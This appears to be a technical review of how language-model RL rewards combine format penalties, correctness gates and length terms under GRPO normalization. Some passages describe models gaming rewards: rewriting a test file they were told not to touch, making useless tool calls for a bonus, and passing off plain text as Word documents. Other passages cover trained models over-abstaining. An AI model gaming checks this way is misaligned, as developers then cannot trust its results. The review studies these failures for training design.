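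This second kind of group is common on hard prompts. If a model's outputs are right 5 per cent of the time and valid half the time, independently, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer. Nearly all of those groups contain both valid and invalid outputs, so the penalty makes them train the model on format alone.

For a reward of 1 or 0 that a rollout earns with probability s, a group of G rollouts has zero variance with probability

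s^G + (1 − s)^G

Under a gate with right-or-wrong task scores, s is the probability that an answer is both valid and right, which is 2.5 per cent in this example. About 82 per cent of groups of eight rollouts then have zero reward variance. Under the penalty, a group has zero variance only if all eight rollouts fall into the same one of the four outcomes, which happens in about 0.5 per cent of groups. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves that, for a two-valued reward like the gate's, the size of the expected GRPO update is at most a constant times √(s(1 − s)), which approaches zero as s does.

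The formula also applies to a plain correctness reward. Bay and Yearick used the measured success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on 215,608 maths problems to estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. A gate makes groups without any reward more common, but it can also create reward differences within some all-correct groups by scoring valid answers above invalid ones.

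### How the standard deviation changes the force of a penalty

The cancellation of λ follows from a general property of two-valued rewards. Bay and Yearick prove that when a group contains only two reward values, the GRPO update equals

σ × (mean direction of the higher-scoring rollouts − mean direction of the lower-scoring ones)

where σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding 1s and 0s, and a rollout's direction is the parameter change that most quickly raises the logarithm of its probability. The formula contains only how many rollouts passed and which ones, so the distance between the two rewards has no effect. Without the division, the multiplier is λσ² under a penalty and σ² under a gate. For one violation among eight right answers σ is 0.33, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the update for a λ of 0.2 about fifteen times as large.

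*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that a bonus proportional to correctness changes no advantage if the other rewards depend only on whether the answer is right, apart from an amount shared by the whole group. This no longer holds when the format score differs between rollouts or the task score varies by degree, because the group then contains more than two reward levels. In the mixed group of eight, for example, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the invalid right answer's advantage from +0.78 to +0.45.

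Li and colleagues give formulas that cover mixed groups. Write μ for a mean within the group, σ² for a variance, and c for the covariance of q and v, which is positive if right answers tend to be valid and negative if they tend to be invalid. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns the sum q + λv, which differs from the additive penalty only by a constant. The advantage of a rollout is

[(q − μ_q) + λ(v − μ_v)] / √(σ_q² + λ²σ_v² + 2λc)

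Proposition 3.2 concerns the product. The reward minus its group mean is

qv − mean(qv) = q(v − μ_v) + μ_v(q − μ_q) − c

and dividing this by the standard deviation of qv gives the advantage. They derived both results for a length score between 0 and 1, but a pass/fail indicator satisfies the same conditions.

In the numerator, the sum multiplies a rollout's deviation in validity by the fixed weight λ, whether the answer is right or wrong. The product multiplies that deviation by the rollout's own task score. In the mixed group of eight, for example, both means are 0.5 and the covariance is 0. An invalid right answer in this group loses 0.5 for being invalid and gains 0.25 for being right, while a valid wrong answer gains nothing for being valid and loses 0.25 for being wrong. Both total −0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives the −0.58 in the table above.

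Li and colleagues conclude that an additive term lets the policy raise its reward through the second score even when the task score provides little signal. In their formula, the weight λ is fixed only before normalization. If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, σ_q and c are zero and the advantage becomes (v − μ_v)/σ_v, which doesn't depend on λ. A penalty therefore has the most effect relative to its nominal size when the task score doesn't vary.

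The covariance between rewards can have a larger effect when it is negative. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can then shrink the shared standard deviation towards zero and turn noise into large advantages. Suppose four rollouts are right but invalid and four are valid but wrong. With λ at 0.9, the right answers earn 0.1 and the wrong ones 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. At 1.1, the right answers earn −0.1 and the advantages swap. At exactly 1, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal. A small change in λ can therefore reverse the whole update for such a group, and the size of the advantages doesn't show that the rewards were nearly tied.

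Multiplication doesn't prevent amplification of this kind when the second score varies by degree. Li and colleagues' method multiplies the task reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

where α sets the strength of the length control. If all eight answers are right and seven have 100 tokens while the eighth has 101, the eighth receives −2.65, for any positive α. More generally, they show that when nearly every answer in a group is right, at least one right answer must receive a zero or negative advantage, however small α is. They therefore choose α so that a right answer of average length usually keeps a non-negative advantage, and discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum task reward.

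Noise in the scores makes the problem worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as a true value plus random error. When the true values in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies mostly error. When a model was trained only on a reward model's quality scores, removing the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to instructions, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong grading. Format checks are usually exact too, but if a faulty check rejects one of eight good answers, that answer gets the full −2.65, even if λ is small.

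However, removing the division can also leave a format rule too weak. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment for *GDPO*, the model trained without the division never produced the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training, but the reward scales suggest another possible cause. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. With the division, a group in which only the format varied could produce an update comparable to any other group's. Without it, the largest possible difference in format had a sixth of the weight of the largest possible difference in correctness.

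### Normalizing the scores separately

*GDPO* also analyses the information GRPO loses by adding rewards before normalizing. Liu and colleagues consider two rollouts, each with two pass/fail scores, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2 and there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 to (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), and zeros to the three ties. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The version used in the examples above would give −1 and +1.) A rollout that passes both checks therefore gets the same advantage whether the other rollout fails one check or both.

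*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that in general GRPO can't distinguish between mixes of rewards that have the same weighted total. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a designer who sets λ has decided how much task quality a violation is worth, and two outputs with equal totals should then count equally. A gate is designed to erase more distinctions than a sum does. Normalizing the total causes a more serious problem, because it also changes how much λ counts from one group to the next.

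Liu and colleagues address this by normalizing each score within the group by its own mean and standard deviation before adding the results. They then normalize the totals across the whole batch of prompts so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. In the two-rollout example, before this second normalization, (0, 1) still gives −0.71 and +0.71, but (0, 2) now gives −1.41 and +1.41.

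The weights are applied after the separate normalization, so λ still has some effect even when the task score doesn't vary. The table shows the advantage of an invalid rollout in the three main examples, with λ at 0.2. The last column uses weights of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for validity, and omits the final batch-wide step, which would rescale all groups alike.

| Invalid rollout | Gate, divided by std | Penalty, divided by std | Penalty, not divided | Penalty, scores normalized separately |
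|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the mixed group | −0.58 | +0.78 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| Only violation among eight right answers | −2.65 | −2.65 | −0.18 | −0.53 |
| One of four violations among eight wrong answers | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Separate normalization still penalizes rare violations more heavily. A single offender among eight is penalized by 2.65 times the weight, while each of four offenders is penalized by the weight itself. The invalid right answer in the mixed group also keeps a positive advantage, so a designer who wants to discourage every violation would need a gate or a much larger weight. Separate normalization doesn't apply to a pure gate, because multiplication produces a single score.

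*LightningRL* (2026) measured how often two rollouts in the same group had nearly identical advantages when a model was trained for both accuracy and speed. It found that separate normalization made such pairs substantially rarer. But the method can't recover every distinction. If three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on the other, each has a total of 1. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues say they are non-zero. Unequal weights would separate the third rollout from the other two, but they would also do so under ordinary GRPO.

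### When a right answer has a negative advantage

In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each proof. Their composite reward adds scores for brevity and lack of repetition to a score for correctness. They prove that a correct proof can still receive a negative advantage, so an update can discourage right answers, which is clearly undesirable in this setting.

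Let α now be the weight on correctness, s the share of proofs in the group that are correct, and r̄₁ and r̄₀ the average additional scores of correct and incorrect proofs. The correct proofs have an average reward of α + r̄₁, and the whole group has an average of

s(α + r̄₁) + (1 − s)r̄₀

When r̄₀ exceeds r̄₁ by more than α, incorrect proofs earn more on average than correct ones. The correct proofs' average reward is then below the group average, so at least one correct proof is also below the group average and has a negative advantage.

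This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yan, Guo and colleagues present it as both. In the earlier group with six valid right answers, one valid wrong answer and one invalid right answer, the right answers average 0.97 and the whole group averages 0.85, but the invalid right answer still falls below the group mean. Right answers therefore get negative advantages much more often than the condition suggests, and a small penalty is enough to cause this once most of the group is right.

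A designer may want training to discourage right answers that break a format rule. A pure gate gives these answers a reward of 0, the lowest possible when task scores are non-negative, so their advantage is zero or negative. With right-or-wrong task scores, a valid right answer earns the maximum reward under both the gate and the penalty, so neither can give it a negative advantage. Training does harm when the additional score measures something optional, like brevity, and it discourages a correct proof for being longer than the others in its group.

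*GDEPO* compares three ways of training the same proof-writing model, with results averaged over ten runs. With a reward for correctness alone, the model solved 84.8 per cent of the problems in MiniF2F-test, a set of formal competition problems. The composite reward with ordinary GRPO shortened the outputs from about 9,600 to 7,900 tokens but lowered the success rate to 83.2 per cent. A modified advantage raised the success rate to 85.3 per cent, with outputs of about 9,000 tokens. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because 30 per cent of the third version's training data was hard problems, against 20 per cent for the others.

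The modification takes the sign of the advantage from correctness and its size from the additional scores. It rescales those scores within the group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A correct proof with rescaled score S gets an advantage of S, and an incorrect one gets −(1 − S). If all the additional scores are equal, correct proofs get +0.5 and incorrect ones get −0.5. The modification switches back to ordinary GRPO on prompts where the share of correct proofs exceeds a chosen threshold.

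If validity were the only additional score, valid right answers in the mixed group of eight would get an advantage of +1, invalid wrong ones −1 and the rest 0. The update would neither reinforce nor discourage the untagged 56. In a group of eight wrong answers, half of them invalid, the invalid ones would get −1 and the valid ones 0, so the model would still learn to avoid format errors on prompts it couldn't solve.

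## Which behaviour earns the most under each design

Over thousands of updates, a policy tends towards the highest-reward behaviour it can reach. Comparing the rewards of whole behaviours therefore shows where a run is likely to settle, which looking at a single update can't.

### When breaking the rule pays

Under an additive penalty, a valid output with task score q₁ earns q₁, and an invalid output with task score q₀ earns q₀ − λ. The invalid output earns more whenever

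q₀ − q₁ > λ

Under an additive penalty, a violation increases the total reward if it raises the task score by more than the penalty. With a penalty λ of 0.2, an invalid output that scores 1.0 receives a reward of 0.8, which is more than a valid output that scores 0.7 receives. A multiplicative gate gives the invalid output 0 and the valid one 0.7.

If λ is larger than the full range of q, a model can't earn more by giving up validity for a better answer. With λ at 1.2, the best invalid output earns −0.2, less than the 0 earned by the worst valid one. Unlike a gate, which gives 0 to all wrong or invalid answers, this penalty ranks a right invalid answer (−0.2) above a wrong invalid one (−1.2), so a model that hasn't mastered the format can still learn the task. A wrong answer also gains 1.2 points by being valid, more than the 1 point it would gain by being right.

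*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports violations that persisted under a mild penalty. A small model kept adding explanations around its tool calls, even when the calls were correct, and predicted extra calls to hedge. Hedging fits the break-even rule, because an extra call with a penalty of 0.1 increases the expected reward if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.1. The explanations are harder to account for, because any positive λ should eventually have removed them if they added nothing to the score. Either they helped the model write correct calls or training stopped too early. The developers switched to zero reward for such outputs.

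In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on several kinds of task at once, the grader initially did little to penalize malformed tool calls. One attempt earned the full reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected its output 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, the parser was rejecting output in every attempt at that kind of task and on 94.3 per cent of turns. The developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and subtracted 0.1 per format error, with a minimum reward of zero. After training collapsed again, they kept the deduction but also ended any attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call.

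The minimum reward of zero weakened the deduction. An attempt that scores 1.0 before deductions falls to zero by its tenth error, so an eleventh doesn't lower its reward further. Errors never lower the reward of an attempt that fails the task, because it starts at zero.

### Invalid answers on prompts the model can't solve

Under a pure gate, a valid wrong answer and an invalid answer both earn 0, so the model gains nothing by staying valid on a prompt it can't solve. If the design adds even a small reward for something else, such as 0.01 for brevity, the model can earn more by dropping a required section.

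In practice, the model often keeps the format on such prompts because it uses the same parameters to write the tags on easy and hard ones. The tie matters more when the model can recognize early that it won't solve a prompt and behave differently on it.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, criticize a related correctness-gated reward for models that answer questions about images and can call tools, for example to crop a picture. Several earlier systems gave a tool bonus whenever the answer was correct and the model had called a tool. A working call then earns no more than a broken one on questions the model can't solve, and a useless call earns the full bonus on questions it can answer without tools. Wang and colleagues report that models learn to make useless calls to get the bonus. They instead scale the tool reward by the share of calls that run successfully and return a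 helpful image.

### When the floor becomes the target

A gate with a floor breaks the tie. With a floor of f, the reward is v(f + q), so a valid output gets at least f on every prompt, even if it makes no real attempt at the task.

Suppose a hard prompt allows two approaches. A short guess is always valid and never right, so it earns f. A long attempt runs out of space before its closing tag 20 per cent of the time, and is both valid and right 1.6 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.8f + 0.016. With f at 0.1, the guess earns 0.1 and the attempt 0.096. In general, the safe guess pays more when

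chance of a valid right answer < f × chance of an invalid output

Lowering f to 0.05 reverses the result, because the guess then earns 0.05 and the attempt earns 0.056. A small floor can therefore break the tie without making guessing the better choice.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse how a floor changes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They assume that every right answer is also valid. Let D be the extra reward for a right answer over a valid wrong one, and let P_right and P_valid be the model's current chances of each outcome. Apart from a constant, the expected reward is D × P_right + f × P_valid. For the reasoning text, its gradient equals

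−D × P_right × ∇KL(reasoning behind right answers ‖ policy) − f × P_valid × ∇KL(reasoning behind valid outputs ‖ policy)

The printed formula omits the minus signs that appear in the version for a plain right-or-wrong reward. Each term pulls the policy's reasoning towards a target, with a weight of D × P_right or f × P_valid. The table gives these weights for D = 1 and f = 0.1.

| Prompt | P_right | P_valid | Weight towards right answers | Weight towards valid outputs |
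|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models will tend to hack the reward on hard prompts where the format is easy. However, the weights overstate this danger once the model reliably follows the format. If 99 per cent of outputs are already valid, the reasoning behind valid outputs is almost the same as the policy's current reasoning, so the second term has little effect. The floor influences the update most while validity still varies between outputs.

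Giving valid wrong answers a negative score doesn't help if the gaps D and f stay the same, because only the gaps affect the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that divides the correctness part by P_right and the format part by P_valid, estimating both from the rollouts. The weights then stay at D and f however hard the prompt is. The correction doesn't help a group with no right answers, which still contains only the format signal. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the correction multiplies its correctness reward by eight.

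*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull towards the easier part of a reward that simply adds correctness and format. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, reached 52.1 per cent accuracy. Discouraging large gradients raised accuracy to 56.2 per cent and slightly lowered the format score. A KL penalty lowered accuracy to 44.2 per cent.

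### The optimum with a drift penalty

A KL penalty also determines how far training can suppress violations. If π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty, the objective is

Σ π(o)R(o) − β Σ π(o) log(π(o)/π₀(o))

The probabilities must total 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the objective, so its derivative must be the same for every output:

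R(o) − β log(π(o)/π₀(o)) − β = constant

Solving for π(o) gives

π*(o) = π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities total 1. The optimum therefore multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(reward difference/β). With β at 0.1, each tenth of a point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the starting model breaks the rule in half its outputs, and its answers are all right on solvable prompts and all wrong on unsolvable ones, regardless of format. The table shows the share of violations left at the optimum for β = 0.1.

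| Design | Odds factor, solvable | Violations left, solvable | Odds factor, unsolvable | Violations left, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 22,026 | 0.005% | 1 | 50% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 7.4 | 12% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Gate with a floor of 0.1 | 59,874 | 0.002% | 2.7 | 27% |

Most prompts lie between these extremes. If the starting model is right 1 per cent of the time, independently of format, the gate leaves violations in about 0.5 per cent of outputs, because the optimum shifts almost all the probability to valid right answers. The gate leaves fewer violations than the penalty when initial accuracy is above about 0.03 per cent. At 0.03 per cent, however, only about one rollout in 7,000 is both valid and right, so a real run may never sample the answers it needs to reach the optimum.

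Lowering β magnifies the effect of every difference in reward. With β at 0.001, a λ of 0.2 multiplies the odds of compliance by e²⁰⁰, so violations that gain nothing practically disappear, while those that gain more than the penalty become just as dominant. The gate's factor on unsolvable prompts remains 1 for any β. Ackermann and colleagues show that replacing the reference model with the current policy has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β. Training for i rounds, each continued to its optimum, is equivalent to one round with β/i. In the table's example, four rounds would reduce the penalty's 12 per cent of violations to 0.03 per cent.

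These figures assume that the trainer uses the rewards unchanged. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales R differently for each prompt. With or without this rescaling, neither design is a hard constraint, because an exponential is never zero and so any output that the starting model could write keeps some probability.

### Choosing a violation rate instead of a price

Without a drift penalty, no fixed λ makes the policy settle at a chosen violation rate, such as 1 per cent. Suppose a model can write a valid output worth 0.7 or an invalid one worth 1.0 before the penalty. The best policy always breaks the rule if λ is below 0.3 and never does if λ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, every violation rate earns the same reward.

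With a drift penalty, the violation rate changes more smoothly as λ changes, but it is no easier to predict. If β is 0.1, the starting violation rate is 50 per cent and breaking the rule has an advantage of 0.3, a final rate of 1 per cent requires a λ of 0.76. If that advantage shrinks to 0.1 during training, the required λ falls to 0.56.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers with a non-negotiable requirement should state the required level and solve that problem directly. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a penalty coefficient that removed about half of a neural network's parameters. They add that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement, just as changing the stated level does, but can be mistaken for routine tuning. For soft preferences, they think a penalty may be the better choice.

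Constrained optimization adjusts λ during the run:

1. The designer chooses a target violation rate d, such as 1 per cent, and usually starts λ at 0.
2. The trainer samples a batch and measures the share of invalid rollouts, c.
3. It changes λ to max(0, λ + η(c − d)), where η is a step size.
4. It updates the policy with the reward q − λ(1 − v).
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on new batches.

With η at 0.5 and a target of 1 per cent, a batch with 21 per cent violations raises λ by 0.1, while a batch with none lowers it by only 0.005, so λ can take many steps to come back down after an overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues could solve one of their test problems only with a controller that damps swings in λ.

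*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) connects this procedure to the drift penalty. Among the distributions that keep average violations below a limit, the one closest to the starting distribution is found by multiplying each starting probability by exp(−λ × violation). This is the exponential form derived above, and the limit determines λ.

Several recent methods for language models adjust λ in this way. *HIPO* (2026) trains the policy to be useful to the user while requiring average compliance with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to stay above a threshold. λ rises when compliance falls short and decays towards zero once the policy meets the threshold. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning and raises λ whenever accuracy falls more than a set tolerance below the original model's.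 *CAPO* (2026) uses adaptive multipliers to choose between rewritten system prompts, without changing the model's parameters. In its comparison, agents trained by GRPO with fixed penalties failed to stay within their limits across all domains.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapt the procedure to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that adding the rewards before normalizing weakens the control, because λ also changes the standard deviation by which the trainer divides. They therefore normalize each score separately, as *GDPO* does, and then apply the multipliers. The procedure in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) does the same.

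Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a driving benchmark whose score multiplies several pass/fail safety checks by a measure of driving quality. They set a target of 99 per cent compliance for three of the checks. The table gives results on the benchmark's real scenes.

| Training | Stays in drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| GRPO with the gated score as reward | 80.0% | 0.612 |
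| GRPO with fixed weights, best version | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| GRPO with adaptive multipliers | 92.8% | 0.774 |

Although the gate was trained on the evaluation score itself, it did worse than the adaptive method. The adaptive method still missed its target on all three checks in these scenes, with compliance between 92.8 and 98.9 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that, in constrained training generally, meeting a limit on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data.

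On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main objective and treated correctness, format and the use of a whole number as constraints. Their 7-billion-parameter model followed the format in 98.9 per cent of answers and was correct in 88.7 per cent. With *GDPO*'s fixed weights, format compliance was 99.0 per cent, but answers were half as long and only 76.8 per cent were correct.

An average target also doesn't restrict which prompts the violations occur on. A policy could meet a 1 per cent limit while concentrating all its violations on the hardest prompts.

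### When doing little is the safest choice

A very large penalty can make a serious attempt too risky. If a trivial valid output earns 0 and an attempt has accuracy a, the attempt pays only if

a > λ × chance of a violation

With λ at 5 and a 10 per cent risk of a format error, attempting the task is worthwhile only if the model's accuracy is above 50 per cent.

Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a small model to accept or reject job applicants, with penalties for wrong decisions instead of format errors. In early experiments, harsh penalties made the model overly cautious and negative about candidates, though they don't report the values. Their final decision score was 2 for a correct acceptance, 0 for a correct rejection, −1 for a wrong acceptance and −2 for a wrong rejection. If F is the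 penalty for a wrong acceptance, accepting has the higher expected score when the chance that the candidate is suitable exceeds F/(4 + F). That threshold is 20 per cent for the final penalty of 1, and would be 75 per cent for a penalty of 12.

Training also used a low learning rate, a β of 0.1 and only 337 steps. Accuracy on 104 test cases rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent, a difference of two candidates. All nine remaining errors were rejections of suitable candidates, so some of the model's caution remained even though the reward favours acceptance.

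The same problem appears when a model may decline to answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *KARL* (2026) found that even λ = 1 caused excessive abstention early in training, from which the policy did not recover. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains how this can happen before the model has learned to solve the task. In a group with no right answers, abstentions score above wrong attempts, so the update discourages trying. A plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise gives that group no update. In the paper's experiments, the penalty led to fewer correct submissions than the plain reward. The paper also shows that rewarding an abstention with ρ is equivalent to a penalty of (λ + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for a wrong answer, so guaranteeing a minimum reward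 for a safe output acts as a penalty on attempts.

A KL penalty may not prevent this collapse into abstention. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), both the reward gradient and the penalty's pull towards the starting model contain the factor s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering, so both fade as the model stops answering. If each prompt had its own parameter, the policy would still settle near the right decision for each one. But because prompts share parameters, losses on many hard questions can suppress answers to easy ones. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten updates to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

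GRPO's normalization also changes the effect of the penalty. If only one rollout in a group answers, λ cancels out, as it does for a lone format violation. Every penalty then acts like λ = 1, so answering breaks even at 50 per cent accuracy, rather than the 82 per cent intended by a designer who chose λ = 4.5.

Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and state its confidence, and withholding low-confidence answers only after training. This adds another parameter to set, the weight on the confidence score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, where c is the stated confidence and k is the weight. An honest model that is right with probability c earns c − kc(1 − c) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer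 with zero confidence earns 0. The honest attempt therefore earns more at any accuracy above zero when k is 1, but only at accuracy above 50 per cent when k is 2.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, reached 38 to 51 per cent accuracy across difficulty levels when the weight k was 1, but almost zero at every level when k was 2. On questions about documents, some of which the researchers had removed, the larger weight reduced accuracy from 63 to 53 per cent on the easy questions and from 20 to 10 per cent on the hard ones. The larger weight made almost no difference on an easier set of maths problems.

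## Choosing a design: what the direct comparisons found

Few experiments change only the way a reward combines its parts. Of those that do, some test a validity gate, some a correctness gate, and some a multiplier that varies by degree. They rarely compare the gate v × q with the penalty q − λ(1 − v) for a plain pass/fail format check, so a designer has to judge how far each result applies to that case.

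### When a sum still rewards cheating

Damani and colleagues compared their gated reward, correctness × D, with the sum correctness + D on two tasks. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the model being trained.

In the bug-fixing task, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired faulty programs from coding competitions, with about 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. People usually fix a program by changing only a few words, while a model trained on correctness alone tends to rewrite the whole program. The sum and the product performed about equally well.

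The other task, Countdown-Code, tests for reward hacking. A 3-billion-parameter model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test program, which it has been told not to change. The reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. The product did much better here, raising true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, and the model cheated in only about 1 per cent of outputs.

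A simplified payoff table shows why. Suppose D is 0 for a rewritten test and 0.5 for any honest attempt, meaning the discriminator can't tell the attempt from a demonstration.

| Output | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest, wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rewritten test | 1 | 0 |

A model that solves 20 per cent of problems honestly earns an average of 0.7 per attempt under the sum, but it can earn 1 by cheating. By the break-even rule for additive penalties, cheating increases the reward because it raises the chance of passing by 0.8 and lowers the discriminator's score by only 0.5. Under the product, honest attempts earn 0.1 on average and cheating earns nothing.

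The same rule explains the small difference in bug fixing. If rewriting a program raised its chance of passing from, say, 60 to 65 per cent, the rewrite would gain 0.05 but lose up to 0.5, so an additive reward would also favour small repairs.

This product has the form of a correctness gate. On Countdown-Code, however, the discriminator acts as a graded validity check because it detects outputs that passed by breaking the rule. So of the experiments favouring multiplication, this one comes closest to testing v × q against an additive penalty. Its main weakness is that Damani and colleagues compared the product only with an equally weighted sum. In the simplified example, any weight above 1.6 on D in the sum would, from the start, reward honest attempts more than cheating. The paper also presents the comparison as a graph, without a table of results.

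The product worked only as well as the discriminator. If D were 0.5 for a rewritten test too, cheating would earn 0.5 under the product, while an honest attempt would still earn only 0.1. Something like this seems to have happened briefly around step 30 of training, when cheating increased before falling back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as the model's work.

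### A gate on files that must open

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested a true validity gate. They trained Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model, as an office assistant that produces spreadsheets, Word documents and reports. A larger model played the user and scored each result from 0 to 1 against a hidden list of criteria. Before that, a program checked that the required files existed and had valid formats, and the reward was

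valid files × score against the criteria

Without the file check, the model could write plain text, name the file as a Word document and still receive partial credit, because the simulated user judged the text inside. In the run without the check, the training reward collapsed after step 40 and the entropy (randomness) of the model's outputs rose sharply. With the gate, entropy stayed stable and the reward kept improving.

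Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the policy's growing use of this shortcut. The partial credit left the model little incentive to write valid files, but it doesn't explain why the reward fell, since a successful shortcut should have kept the reward high. The malformed files may have been part of a wider instability. The published comparison covers one model on one set of tasks.

The experiment compared a gate with no check at all, so it supports checking the files but can't show that a gate beats a penalty. A small penalty might well have failed, because a malformed report with good text could still have scored higher than a weak but valid one.

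### Length penalties that multiply

Two groups compared reward designs for keeping a model's reasoning short. A format penalty stops affecting the policy once its outputs pass the check, but an output can nearly always be shorter, so an additive length term keeps pushing the policy toward shorter outputs.

Li and colleagues compared adding a length score to the task reward with multiplying the two. With the additive version, length fell quickly and the task reward deteriorated at every weight they tried. The multiplicative version kept improving. They also tried the length reward from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, which adds a length term even when the answer is wrong. That run collapsed, which they attribute to the additive form.

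This evidence concerns a continuous multiplier. It is consistent with the earlier point that adding a length term to the reward still favors shorter answers in groups where every answer is wrong, while multiplying by one doesn't.

Multiplication doesn't guarantee a good result, though, as another of their comparisons shows. It includes a method called Efficiently, which subtracts a length penalty only from right answers. For right-or-wrong task scores, this is also a product:

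R − λR × s = R(1 − λs)

where R is the task reward and s is a length score between 0 and 1. The table compares versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
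| Efficiently, λ = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Efficiently, λ = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues' multiplier | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The Efficiently method lost 11 to 27 points on MATH500 even though its reward is a product. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to how it measures each answer's length, in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems the answers have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess. Their own method divides by the average length, which, unlike the standard deviation, doesn't shrink towards zero as the model's answers become similar in length.

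That is probably not the whole explanation. With a λ of 0.01, length can change a right answer's reward by at most 0.01, while a wrong answer lowers the reward by about 1. A term that small can dominate an update only when every answer in the group is right and GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation. Li and colleagues discard those groups when they train with their own multiplier, so some of the multiplier's advantage may come from discarding them.

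The multiplier also did well on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Training on the task reward alone raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.4 to 57.1 per cent, using about 11,100 tokens per answer. With the multiplier, accuracy reached 60.1 per cent with about 7,900 tokens. Models trained with other length-control methods scored between 47.9 and 51.7 per cent, but these were existing releases from other teams, trained with different recipes.

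Li and colleagues say that multiplying removes the need for the weight λ, but their method still has a strength setting, α. They chose its values in short calibration runs, using 0.33 for maths and 0.00133 for chat, which is about 250 times smaller. When they raised α to 1, answers became much shorter and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

### Rewarding brevity only in right answers

Liu and colleagues tested a length reward gated on correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. The ordinary reward gave one point for a right answer and one for staying within the limit. The conditioned reward gave the length point only if the answer was right.

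| Answer | Ordinary sum | Conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Right, too long | 1 | 1 |
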